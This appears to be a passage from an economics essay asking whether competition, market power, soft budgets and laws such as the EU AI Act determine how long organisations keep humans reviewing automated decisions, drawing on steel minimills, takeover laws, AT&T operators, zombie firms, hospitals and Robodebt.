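If the 7.5% productivity advantage were the whole cost difference, selection responsiveness would be about 1.4, higher than any of the estimates for manufacturing as a whole. The true value is probably lower. In 1982 integrated plants also paid almost 20% more for inputs, mainly because they used more energy-intensive materials. If materials were about half their costs, the total cost gap was nearer 18% that year. If the gap had been that large throughout, selection responsiveness would be about 0.6.

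Sheet steel changed much more slowly. It needs higher quality, and minimills couldn't make it until the mid-1980s. Even in 1997 they produced only about 15% of hot-rolled sheet. Integrated plants closed mainly where they competed directly with minimills. A plant that made only sheet in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than one that made only bar. The estimate is similar among integrated plants alone, though less certain because there were only 78 of them.

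These closures helped raise the overall productivity of integrated plants by 24% over the period, compared with 10% for minimills. By 2002 the two kinds of plant were about equally productive. Less than half of the integrated plants' gain came from improvements inside plants. The rest came from closures, new plants and the movement of business towards more productive plants.

Productivity across the steel industry rose by 22% over four decades, and Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015) attribute a third of the increase to minimills displacing the older technology. One calculation in their 2013 manuscript gives a smaller share, 23%. Both shares are large compared with the tenth or less that Dosi and colleagues typically found for movement between firms, though they measured change over seven years.

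Several conditions made selection unusually strong in the market for steel bars. Buyers could get much the same bar from a minimill as from an older plant, and minimills could start small. As demand collapsed, American steel shipments fell from about $100 billion in the early 1970s to $40 billion a decade later, so older plants couldn't rely on a growing market to replace the customers they lost. Minimills' prices also fell from about 1.8 times marginal cost in 1963 to 1.1 times in 2002, which left high-cost bar producers little room to make a profit.

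But the most important condition was that a plant couldn't change its technology. An integrated mill with a blast furnace can't become a minimill, so the new method could spread only if new plants opened and old ones shrank or closed. An insurer can stop having people review claims without building anything, so it would probably do that before competition forced it to close.

Even in steel, a company that owned both minimills and older, integrated plants could move production to the minimills and survive the closure of the integrated plants. About 9% of firms owned both types, and they produced 43% of the industry's output. Counting plant closures therefore overstates how many companies competition eliminated.

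Windscreen claims may be like steel bars, simple and similar enough that a new company with cheap software could settle them as well as anyone. Injury claims are more like sheet steel, where the cheaper method can't yet match the quality that customers need. The limits of what minimills could make protected integrated mills for decades, but minimills' share of the sheet market rose substantially after 1997.

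## Market power and managerial slack

A firm's ability to afford human control depends on its profit margin as well as the cost of that control. Suppose two insurers each take in $100 million a year, and human reviewers would cost each a net $4 million, or 4% of revenue. One has a margin of 15% without reviewers, so it would still earn 11% with them. The other has a margin of 3%, so reviewers would turn its $3 million profit into a $1 million loss. With $5 million in reserve, it could keep the reviewers for five years.

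A margin of 15% usually requires some market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost without losing customers to rivals. A trusted brand, a patent or a shortage of competitors can provide it. Market power gives a firm slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to survive, which managers can spend on aims other than profit. The more profitable insurer could spend its slack on reviewers, but also on higher salaries or a grander head office, depending on what its managers want and who can stop them.

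### The quiet life and X-inefficiency

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He meant that managers without serious competitors may prefer an easy time to the highest possible profit. Managers at an insurer in that position could keep their reviewers to avoid months of argument with the staff over dismissing them.

In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting waste X-inefficiency, which means producing at a higher cost than a firm's technology and inputs allow. One of his examples was two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one produced twice as much per worker as the other. When new managers took over the less productive refinery, it improved rapidly with the same workforce.

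George Stigler objected in 1976 that what Leibenstein called waste was usually somebody pursuing a different goal. A manager who works less hard produces less oil but enjoys more leisure, and an economist who counts only the oil will mistake the manager's choice for inefficiency. An insurer might likewise spend $4 million on reviewers because its chief executive dislikes leaving decisions to software. By Stigler's reasoning, the insurer isn't inefficient, because it produces something the chief executive values as well as settled claims.

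Stigler's point is fair, but somebody still pays the $4 million, and if the chief executive owns few shares, it is mostly other people. The distinction between a mistake and a choice also helps predict how long the reviewers will stay. Managers who keep reviewers because they have never compared the costs may dismiss them after reading a consultant's report, while managers who know the cost and accept it will keep them until somebody with more power objects.

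### What managers did when takeovers became harder

Shareholders often object to the cost of human reviewers, but they rarely run the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the shares. A chief executive with 1% of the shares would bear only $40,000 of a $4 million bill for reviewers.

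The threat of a hostile takeover restrains such managers, because a buyer who acquires the company against their wishes can replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made these takeovers harder. Once a buyer held a large stake, the laws blocked mergers and asset sales between the buyer and the company for three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Many buyers at the time borrowed heavily and repaid the debt by selling parts of the company, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

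Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to find out what managers do with more freedom. A state's law covers companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. After Delaware passed its law in 1988, for example, they could compare two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and one by a California company. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had new protection.

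In the protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier study of whole firms, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, found a rise of 1% to 2%, or about $500 a year. Protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so their size didn't change significantly. Productivity and the return on capital fell. The results fit Hicks better than empire building, since closing and opening plants are both hard work, and managers who wanted to build empires should have expanded their companies.

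Slack that lets managers live a quiet life preserves whatever practice a firm already has. Claims reviewers are white-collar workers, and abolishing their department would be unpleasant, so a manager who wants a quiet life would probably leave them alone. But the same manager probably wouldn't create a review department at an insurer that had none, or rebuild one that a predecessor had closed.

In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Giroud and Mueller (2009) asked whether the same laws had less effect where firms faced strong competition. They used data on 10,960 companies from 1976 to 1995 and measured each industry's concentration by summing the squares of its firms' market shares. An industry with ten equal firms scores 0.1, and one with two equal firms scores 0.5.

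After the laws passed, companies' operating profit fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points as a share of assets, from a typical 7.4%. It fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by only 0.1 points in the least concentrated fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of inputs rose only in industries with weak competition. When newspapers first reported on the laws, share prices fell significantly in concentrated industries but not in competitive ones.

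These figures show roughly how much human control the extra slack could pay for. In a company whose yearly revenue equals its assets, 1.5 points is 1.5% of revenue. That would cover reviewers with a small net cost, but not the $4 million in the example. The 0.1 points in competitive industries would cover almost nothing. However, the figures include only the slack that the laws added, and a company with market power may already have had much more.

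The legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan questioned in 2016 whether the laws changed anything, arguing that boards could already block hostile bids with a poison pill, a device that makes a large stake prohibitively expensive to acquire. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry replied in 2018 that the laws did give some companies extra protection, but agreed that many studies had ignored the other defences those companies had. The exact sizes of the effects are therefore doubtful. The difference between concentrated and competitive industries is harder to explain away, because laws that changed nothing should not have produced it.

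Theory doesn't guarantee that competition reduces slack, either. Giroud and Mueller recount that it does in a model Oliver Hart published in 1983, but that David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that this result is easily reversed. One reason it might reverse is that competition can reduce the reward for effort as well as the room for slack. Saving $1 a claim is worth $1 million to an insurer that settles a million claims, but only $100,000 to each of ten insurers that split those claims equally.

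### When competition reaches a sheltered industry

James Schmitz studied what happened when iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes suddenly faced strong competition. The mines had supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition, because ore is expensive to transport. In the early 1980s, world steel production collapsed and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price.

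Schmitz reported in 2005 that output per worker in the American and Canadian mines then doubled in a few years, after changing little in the previous decade. Most of the gain came from new work practices. Union contracts had limited who could do which job, so a machine might stand idle until the right repairman arrived. The mines and unions relaxed those rules, which reduced overstaffing and kept machines running longer.

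The old rules illustrate Stigler's point. They gave miners easier and more secure jobs, so part of what looked like waste was a benefit to the workforce. But the benefit lasted only while the mines could afford it. The surviving mines dug much the same ore with much the same technology, but used roughly half as much labour per ton as before.

The mines changed their practices within a few years because managers and unions both believed the mines would otherwise close. Selection usually works far more slowly. At the rates economists have measured in manufacturing, shifts in market share alone would take a century or more to remove a practice that costs 5%. If an insurer keeps human reviewers only because it has no strong rivals, it could drop them as quickly as the mines changed once a strong rival arrives.

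Matthew Backus (2020) tested more directly whether competition raises productivity by selecting among firms or by changing what they do. He studied ready-mixed concrete, where Syverson had attributed the higher productivity of crowded markets to the failure of the weakest plants. If that is the main reason, competition should remove the least productive plants and shift business towards the most productive ones.

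Backus found no evidence that more competitive markets drove out more of the unproductive concrete plants or shifted more demand to productive ones. Plants in those markets seemed to be more productive because competition had changed the plants themselves, perhaps through better management or specialisation. Concrete is only one industry, and specialisation has little to do with managerial slack. Still, the result matters for human control because concrete plants are the standard example of selection. If competition mostly changes firms even there, it could lead firms in an industry to drop their human reviewers and stay in business.

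### AT&T and its telephone operators

A dominant firm can also keep people in a job long after a machine exists that can do it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes the case of AT&T, the American telephone company. In its early networks, operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978.

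Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, so they were a major expense. The company's engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators it needed by 70% to 80%. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of the period, so managerial slack is one possible explanation for its delay in adopting the technology.

Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on two other causes. One is that almost everything else in the business depended on the operators. They timed calls for billing, helped customers who had the wrong number and handled emergencies. Customers asked for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T put letters next to the digits. The company also needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and sometimes new buildings.

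Their model shows why such connections can block automation. Suppose automating one central task saves a firm an amount a in each activity that depends on it, but costs b in each because the machine doesn't fit the manual work around it. If b is larger than a, automating that task alone loses money, so the firm has to change the whole system or leave it as it is. For example, an insurer might save 50 cents a claim by letting software approve payments, but spend 70 cents more because its appeals staff can't work from the software's records. Whatever its profit margin, the insurer would then keep its human reviewers until it rebuilt its appeals process too.

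The other cause is the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching became slow and expensive in big cities but worked well in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller cities.

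Market power may still have contributed to the delay. Independent telephone companies were using Strowger's switches in several cities by 1904, about 15 years before AT&T's first installation. But AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. AT&T also faced thousands of independent competitors between 1894 and a legal settlement in 1913, so part of the delay happened while it had rivals.

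Regulation also had mixed effects on AT&T's incentive to automate. Regulators limited the company's return on capital, which reduced the reward for cutting costs, but AT&T could use spending on new equipment to justify higher prices. Feigenbaum and Gross add that Britain and Australia took about as long as AT&T to automate. This comparison is weak evidence about market power, because state postal services ran the telephones in both countries and had no more reason to fear competitors than AT&T did.

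They suspect that more competition would have slowed automation, because each company would have had fewer calls over which to spread the cost of the switches. They cite research on cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-saving kilns where they had more competitors. We therefore can't tell from the AT&T case how many years of delay market power caused, but the case shows that a firm with little competition can survive for decades while it works out how to change.

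The operators connected calls and didn't approve anybody's decisions, so their disappearance isn't a direct example of lost human control. When a city's exchange switched to dialling, the number of operators fell by almost half while the number of managers and quality-control staff grew slightly, so supervisors made up a larger share of the smaller workforce.

### Two models of market power and automation

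Firms can also have market power in hiring. When an area has few employers, they can pay workers less than their work is worth without losing them all. Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, models firms that have this power over workers but sell in a perfectly competitive market. In the model, firms automate fewer jobs as this power increases.

For example, suppose a worker produces $100 a day and a machine in the same job would earn the firm $15 after its own costs. If many employers compete for staff, the wage might be $92, which leaves the firm only $8, so it buys the machine. With few employers, the wage might be $80, and the firm keeps the worker because it is left with $20. The worker is more productive than the machine in both cases, but the firm chooses whichever leaves it more profit.

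The result depends on the firm having a limited number of jobs to automate, so that installing a machine means giving up the profit on a worker. It suggests that an insurer that is the main employer in a small town may keep its human reviewers because their low pay would reduce the net control cost. The insurer would not need market power over its customers.

Balmaceda also compares 722 local labour markets in the United States. The probability of finding a company that installs robots was 5 to 7.5 percentage points lower where job vacancies were one standard deviation more concentrated among a few employers. This is a correlation, and concentrated areas may differ in ways the controls miss. A similar correlation across countries was no longer statistically significant after controlling for national income.

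But size can also give an employer a reason to automate, because a very large employer can push up wages by trying to hire more people. AT&T hired so many young women as operators that its managers feared it would soon need most of those in American cities.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model firms that automate too much because their rivals bear most of the lost spending. They use the model to examine market power over customers. In the model, no firm automates if there are ℓ/s or fewer firms, where ℓ is the spending lost per automated job and s is the saving.

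Under the paper's illustrative assumptions about workers' spending, ℓ is 35% of a wage. If AI does a job for 90% of the wage, s is 10% and the threshold is 3.5, so an industry with three firms keeps all its workers, while one with four starts to replace them. If AI costs 80% of the wage, only a monopolist keeps all its workers. Once AI costs less than 65%, even a monopolist automates. In this model, market power protects jobs only while the saving from AI is small.

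More capable AI gives competing firms another incentive to automate. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates ahead of its rivals can take some of their customers. A monopolist lacks this incentive because it has no rivals. If all firms automate equally, none gains market share, but any firm that held back would have lost customers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect over-automation to persist under most forms of imperfect competition, though they give only an informal argument for this. An insurer with a strong brand but several rivals would still ignore most of the spending lost through its layoffs. Their model also concerns jobs rather than human control.

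### Owners who want the money back

Potential buyers, as well as competitors, might notice that the insurer earning 11% with reviewers could earn 15% without them. If investors value companies at ten times yearly profit, its shares are worth $110 million with the reviewers and $150 million without them. A buyer who planned to dismiss the reviewers could offer shareholders up to 36% more than the market price. If the reviewers cost a net $1 million a year instead of $4 million, the buyer could offer only about 7% more. Takeover bids usually have to exceed the market price by much more than that, so a small net control cost is unlikely to attract a bid by itself.

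Takeovers do lead to cuts of this kind. Li (2011), in *Productivity, Restructuring, and the Gains from Takeovers*, used American census data to follow factories after takeovers. The new owners substantially reduced investment, wages and employment, yet output stayed level with that of comparable factories. They also closed many factories, particularly inefficient ones. These changes help explain why the merging companies' shares rose when they announced the deal. But buyers don't choose targets at random, and some targets might have improved without a takeover.

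Activist hedge funds buy a modest stake in a company and campaign for new policies or directors. Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015), in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, found that the factories of targeted companies became more productive over the following three years, while their workers' wages and hours stagnated.

Private equity firms buy companies outright, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Suppose one buys the insurer for $130 million and makes it responsible for $80 million of debt at 9% interest. The insurer now owes $7.2 million a year in interest, which leaves less than $4 million of its $11 million profit. It has the same customers and market power as before, but most of the profit that gave it slack now goes to its lenders.

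Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues tracked 3,200 American companies that went through such buyouts between 1980 and 2005. They reported in 2014 that the buyouts caused a modest net loss of jobs, but that the numbers of jobs created and destroyed were both much larger. Productivity rose, mainly because the companies closed their less productive sites and opened or bought better ones. Owners like these would likely cut a review department that cost more than it saved.

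A founder who holds most of the votes can refuse all such offers. An insurer with such a founder and a 15% margin could keep its reviewers as long as the founder wanted them and customers stayed.

### Slack that pays for removing people

Managers can also spend slack on removing human control. Replacing reviewers costs money before it saves any, and the attempt may fail. The insurer with the 15% margin can risk $5 million on a claims system that might not work, and try again if it fails, while the one with the 3% margin can't risk it once. AT&T's laboratories worked on automatic switching almost continuously from 1907, twelve years before the company installed any.

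A manager's own preferences could favor either keeping the reviewers or dismissing them. One manager may keep them to avoid confrontation, while another may want to be known for running the first insurer without them. Keeping reviewers also takes work every year, so a manager might accept one unpleasant round of dismissals for a quieter life afterwards.

Market power would then let the insurer keep the automation, even if it was a mistake. Suppose the reviewers had been catching enough wrong payments to save it a net $2 million a year. Dismissing them would lower its margin from 15% to 13%, and no competitor would force it to hire them back.

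## Soft budget constraints and organisations that do not live by profit

The insurer with a 3% margin could pay for reviewers only until its reserve ran out. If a government or a bank covered its loss every year, the insurer could keep them indefinitely. Friedman made an exception for firms with outside support. Such support is common in some economies and in many public services.

### Kornai and the firms that could not fail

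The economist János Kornai watched state enterprises in socialist Hungary make losses year after year without closing. He first wrote about the problem in 1976 and expanded on it in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), he explains that an organisation's budget constraint softens when its spending no longer depends strictly on its earnings, because another institution, typically the state, will pay the excess.

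Suppose a state insurer loses $1 million a year on its reviewers. The government could cover the loss with a subsidy, waive $1 million of the insurer's tax, or have a state bank give it a loan that nobody expects it to repay. If the government also sets the price of insurance, it could allow higher premiums instead. This last method is the hardest to notice because the insurer's accounts no longer show a loss.

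Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, describes the softness of a budget constraint as the manager's expectation of rescue, which can take any probability between zero and one. A single rescue doesn't make a constraint soft. Suppose an insurer has a 20% chance of running out of money within five years if it keeps its reviewers, and a 5% chance if it dismisses them. If there is no hope of rescue, dismissing them lowers its risk of closing by 15 percentage points. If the managers think a rescue is 90% likely, they expect dismissal to lower that risk by only 1.5 points, and they may well decide it isn't worth the trouble.

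Kornai also argued that a soft budget constraint makes firms respond less to prices. This prevents higher wages from reducing the use of labour in either of the ways Alchian expected. Managers have little reason to employ fewer people, and the firms that employ the most don't close.

### Why a lender pays twice

Kornai (2014), in a later essay also called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, objects to confining the idea to socialist firms. Before *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), most explanations of soft budgets were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. The paper showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up providing a soft budget.

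In their model, a project needs one unit of money to start. A good project finishes in one period and returns, say, 1.3. A poor project returns nothing after the first period and needs a second unit, after which it returns 1.5. The lender can't tell them apart until it has already spent the first unit. Stopping a poor project at that point would lose the lender 1, while paying the second unit reduces the overall loss to 0.5, so the lender pays again.

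If the lender could credibly threaten to stop funding poor projects, their managers would not start them, because they benefit only if the project is finished. But the managers can work out that the lender will keep paying, so they apply. If four-fifths of applicants have good projects, the lender makes an average of 0.14 per applicant (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). That is enough to keep it lending, but it would make 0.24 per original applicant if the managers of poor projects did not apply.

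In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, managers have poor projects from the outset, but the economists note that how the first stage goes could instead depend on what managers do. If so, an insurer's managers who expect a second loan whatever they spend would have little reason to find out whether their reviewers are worth the money.

Spreading credit among many lenders can harden the budget constraint. Suppose the first lender has no money left and must persuade another to provide the second unit. The return on a poor project depends on how closely the first lender supervises it, which the second lender can't observe. The first lender supervises less because it has to share the return with the second. If this lowers the expected return from 1.5 to 0.9, nobody will fund the second period, and managers with poor projects stop applying.

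But scattered lenders also abandon good projects that pay off slowly. Human control that pays for itself by preventing one disaster in fifty years is an extreme case, so a hard budget constraint could remove it even where it was a good investment.

A soft budget constraint may not save the review department either. In the basic model the lender has all the bargaining power, so it can attach conditions to the second payment. If the insurer would return 1.5 with its reviewers and 1.6 without them, the lender has a reason to keep the insurer alive but will want it to drop the reviewers.

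### Zombie firms

Companies that survive on this kind of lending are called zombie firms. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) studies them in the aftermath of Japan's crash. Share prices fell by about 60% in three years, commercial land later lost half its value, and many borrowers could no longer repay. But the banks had to meet international minimum capital standards, and admitting a bad loan used up capital. A bank that classified a loan of $100 million as "at risk" usually had to set aside $70 million. If it restructured the loan on easier terms, it had to set aside at most $15 million.

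By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed firms in the study were receiving subsidised credit. They held about 15% of the assets, so they were smaller than average. These zombie firms kept workers they would otherwise have dismissed and went on selling, which raised wages and lowered prices for other firms. Healthy firms invested and hired less in industries with more zombies. Caballero and colleagues estimate that investment was 4% to 36% a year lower, depending on the industry, than it would have been if zombies had stayed as rare as before.

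They also cite research finding that, in many Japanese industries, the firms that closed were more productive than those that survived.

So a rescue can protect reviewers' jobs at one firm and endanger them at another. If bank support lets a failing insurer sell policies below cost, a healthy rival may have to dismiss its reviewers to match the price, even though it was the more efficient firm.

Economists disagree about how to count zombies. In their study of Japan, Caballero and colleagues compare the interest a firm pays with the least an excellent borrower would pay. If the best borrowers pay 2%, a firm that owes $100 million and pays only $1.5 million in interest counts as a zombie, even if it makes a profit of $5 million. *The Walking Dead?* (2017), a study of OECD countries, instead counts old firms that persistently struggle to meet their interest payments. An old firm with the same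 debt that owes $3 million in interest every year and earns $2.5 million would be a zombie by this test but not by the Japanese one.

Each test has a weakness. Identifying zombies by their poor results makes it almost true by definition that industries full of them do badly, which is why Caballero and colleagues avoided it. Their own test misses firms whose banks lend to them at normal rates so that they can pay off old loans. *Lending to Unhealthy Firms* notes that some supposed zombies had bad finances but sound operations, so lending them more wasn't necessarily a mistake. For example, an insurer that settles claims more cheaply than any other could fall into this group if it borrowed too much to buy its headquarters.

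The number of firms counted as zombies can depend heavily on the test used. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reported in 2018 that about 12% of listed firms in 14 advanced economies were zombies in 2016, judged by age and interest payments. When they counted only those firms for which investors also had low expectations, the share was about half as large.

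There is more agreement that the number of zombie firms has grown. *The Walking Dead?* finds an increase from the mid-2000s, and Albuquerque and Iyer (2023), in *The Rise of the Walking Dead*, find a worldwide increase over two decades among both private and listed companies. The most recent study, *Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (2026) from the BIS, covers ten economies and attributes the rise to weak banks that keep renewing loans. Its data end in 2021, before the current generation of AI.

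Zombies still face some selection. *Fear the walking dead*, which follows firms in one OECD country, finds that the most productive zombies restructure and the least productive close. But a zombie's productivity has to fall much lower than another firm's before it closes. In Syverson's terms, the cost cutoff is higher for a zombie. If ordinary insurers have to close when a claim costs them more than $22, a zombie might last until it costs $25, which leaves ample room for a net control cost of 60 cents.

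Governments can also take this protection away. *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation* finds that reforms which make companies easier to restructure, and failure less ruinous for their founders, may reduce the capital tied up in zombie firms. Part of the improvement comes from weak firms that restructure and stay in business. Those firms would have an obvious reason to cut reviewers who cost more than they save.

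### What takes the place of bankruptcy

Unlike zombie firms, many large employers are only partly, or not at all, expected to make a profit, and their survival depends on someone other than paying customers.

| Organisation | Where most of its money comes from | What takes the place of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Taxes | Voters change the government, which can cut the agency's budget or abolish it |
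| State firm | Sales and government support | Ministers sell it, break it up or refuse it more money |
| Non-profit | Donations, grants and fees | Donors and grant-makers give to somebody else |
| University | Fees, public money and research grants | Students go elsewhere, or an accrediting body withdraws its recognition |
| Hospital | Public or private health insurance | Insurers stop paying it, accreditors fail it, or its owner closes it |
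| Utility with cost-based prices | Customers, at prices a regulator approves | The regulator refuses to let it recover a cost |

These substitutes can favour human control or work against it. Donors might desert a counselling charity if they learned that software was answering its helpline. But donors also like charities with low overheads, and staff who check other people's work look like overheads.

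State firms can be especially hard to close. *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* argues that officials who supervise a failing state firm prefer to keep it afloat and hope for a recovery, because selling it would mean admitting their own failure. This preference depends on the officials' careers and has little to do with how the firm makes decisions. Under such officials, a state insurer could survive for decades whether it kept its human reviewers or paid claims automatically and badly.

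A utility's incentive to keep human reviewers depends partly on how the regulator sets its prices. Suppose a power company has $100 million of capital and $40 million of yearly running costs, including $1 million for people who review decisions to disconnect customers. The regulator allows it to recover its costs and earn 8% on its capital, so it collects $48 million a year. If it dismisses the reviewers, it keeps the yearly saving only until the next price review, when the regulator lowers its prices to match. That weakens the incentive to cut them. But if it replaces them with $5 million of software that counts as capital, it may earn another $400,000 a year. If that return exceeds what the utility pays to raise the money, it profits from replacing the reviewers.

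Late in his career, Kornai studied Hungarian hospitals, which show how long an organisation can last without balancing its books. He counted a hospital as in trouble if its overdue bills from suppliers exceeded 3% of its yearly spending. Of 42 hospitals in trouble in mid-2002, none closed until 2007, when five closed or merged. In 2002 alone, 36 of the 42 were rescued in some way, and 19 were still in trouble at the end of the year. Some rescues raised the price the hospital received for each treatment. Of the 38 hospitals included in a large rescue in 1996, 16 needed another rescue in 2002.

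Kornai's explanation starts with patients, who want a doctor who listens, consults colleagues and takes time over the diagnosis, and who usually pay little or nothing extra for it. Doctors, hospital directors and local politicians face similar temptations, so each passes the bill up to the next level. The people who would most want a human decision in a hospital therefore do not pay for it, which should help human control survive there. Yet by the end of 2003, 27 of the 42 hospitals had got themselves out of trouble through measures such as restructuring and cost-cutting.

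### Hospitals that gain patients

Such organisations can still face selection. Most American hospitals are non-profit or public, and insured patients seldom choose between them on price. Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, asked whether better hospitals nevertheless attract more patients. They compared hospitals on measures such as heart attack survival, adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival.

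Hospitals that performed better had larger market shares and grew more over the following years. The relationship was stronger among patients with more choice of hospital, which suggests that patients, or the doctors who refer them, were responding to quality. Some of the link between performance and market share could come from large hospitals getting better through practice, but that doesn't easily explain why the better hospitals later grew faster.

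This is selection for results that patients and doctors can see, and it affects human control differently from price competition. Suppose two hospitals use AI to read scans, and one has a radiologist check every reading. If the checks save lives, that hospital may gain patients even though its costs are higher. If the radiologist overrules the software when the software is right, the hospital without checks may gain them instead. In both cases, the cost of the checks matters only if it uses up money the hospital needs for something else.

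Most public agencies face even less selection. A person who dislikes how a welfare office decides claims can't take the application to a rival office, so the remaining pressure on the office comes from politicians and budgets.

### When one order covers a whole service

Suppose a benefits agency has $206 million a year and spends $20.60 settling each claim, including 60 cents for reviewers, so it can settle ten million claims. If applications rise by 3% and its budget doesn't, it can either leave 300,000 people waiting or dismiss the reviewers and settle 10.3 million claims at $20 each. An insurer could stop taking new customers or raise its premiums, but the agency can do neither.

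Human control of a national service can change much faster than market selection can change an industry, because a minister can remove it in one budget.

Australia came close to this with its Robodebt scheme. The government wanted to recover more overpaid welfare, so from 2016 it largely automated the search for people who owed money. Software compared tax records with benefit payments and spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and then spent half a year on benefits would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had no job. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to prove the software wrong, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

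The government conceded in court in 2019 that debts calculated this way were unlawful. It repaid them, and in September 2025 agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in the current sense, but the case shows that a public body without competitors can keep using a faulty system until a court case stops it. A private insurer with the same fault would have lost customers or looked worse than its rivals.

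More recently, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, ProPublica reported in June 2025. The program read only the opening pages of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its employees reviewed contracts before it cancelled any. If so, people kept the final decision, but they worked from a list that software had drawn up hastily and badly.

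Public bodies have also chosen to keep people in charge. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, announced a six-year trial to begin in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare agrees to pay, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The trial therefore requires a person at the step where a profit-seeking insurer has the least reason to pay for one. However, the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so they gain when their clinicians refuse treatments.

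Amsterdam's city government spent years building a system to flag welfare applications for investigation, and tried hard to make it fair. According to a joint investigation that MIT Technology Review published in June 2025, the system showed new biases in a live trial and did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam dropped the system and left its staff to choose which applications to investigate.

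These cases can't show whether public bodies keep human control longer than firms on average, because that would take years of data on both. They do suggest that the answer depends on how officials use their freedom from competition. Amsterdam's officials could run a trial, wait for the results and give up software they had already paid for, because no cheaper city was about to take over their applicants. Australia's ministers had the same freedom and used it to keep an unlawful scheme going for more than three years.

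## Laws that require human control

A government can require human control throughout a private industry as well as in its own offices. Suppose reviewers cost insurers a net 60 cents on a $20 claim, and a new law makes every insurer employ them. No insurer can now save that 3% by doing without reviewers, so the cost gap between rivals is zero. In the replicator equation, market shares then stop changing, however sensitive customers are to price.

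When insurers compete closely, customers pay most of the 60 cents through higher premiums. Every insurer's costs have risen by the same amount, so one that raises its price to cover the increase loses few customers to rivals. A monopolist may pass on only about half, because it already charges as much as it profitably can.

The gap returns wherever the law doesn't apply. Small firms may be exempt, foreign firms may sell into the market under looser rules, and customers may switch to a product the law doesn't cover. For example, if a law requires two people in every locomotive but not in every truck, shippers may switch to trucks.

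### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess loan applicants, or price life and health insurance. Software that settles windscreen claims isn't on the list, so an insurer could stop having people review those claims without breaking this rule.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. But Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two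 qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to trained staff with enough authority. It cites draft guidelines in which the Commission warns that adding a person who can't in practice overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

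None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The reasons it gives are late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps its 2026 credit software can therefore avoid a cost that a rival with a 2028 system has to pay, which gives it a reason to put off major improvements. Foreign firms get less of an advantage, because the Act also covers them when their systems' output affects people in the EU.

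### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on software that helps employers discipline or fire people. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such software. If an employer relies primarily on it, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the software's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

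A union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protection from management by algorithm, and some federal aircraft and defence work is exempt. But among employers the law covers, a firm that has a manager check each dismissal no longer competes with one that lets software decide alone.

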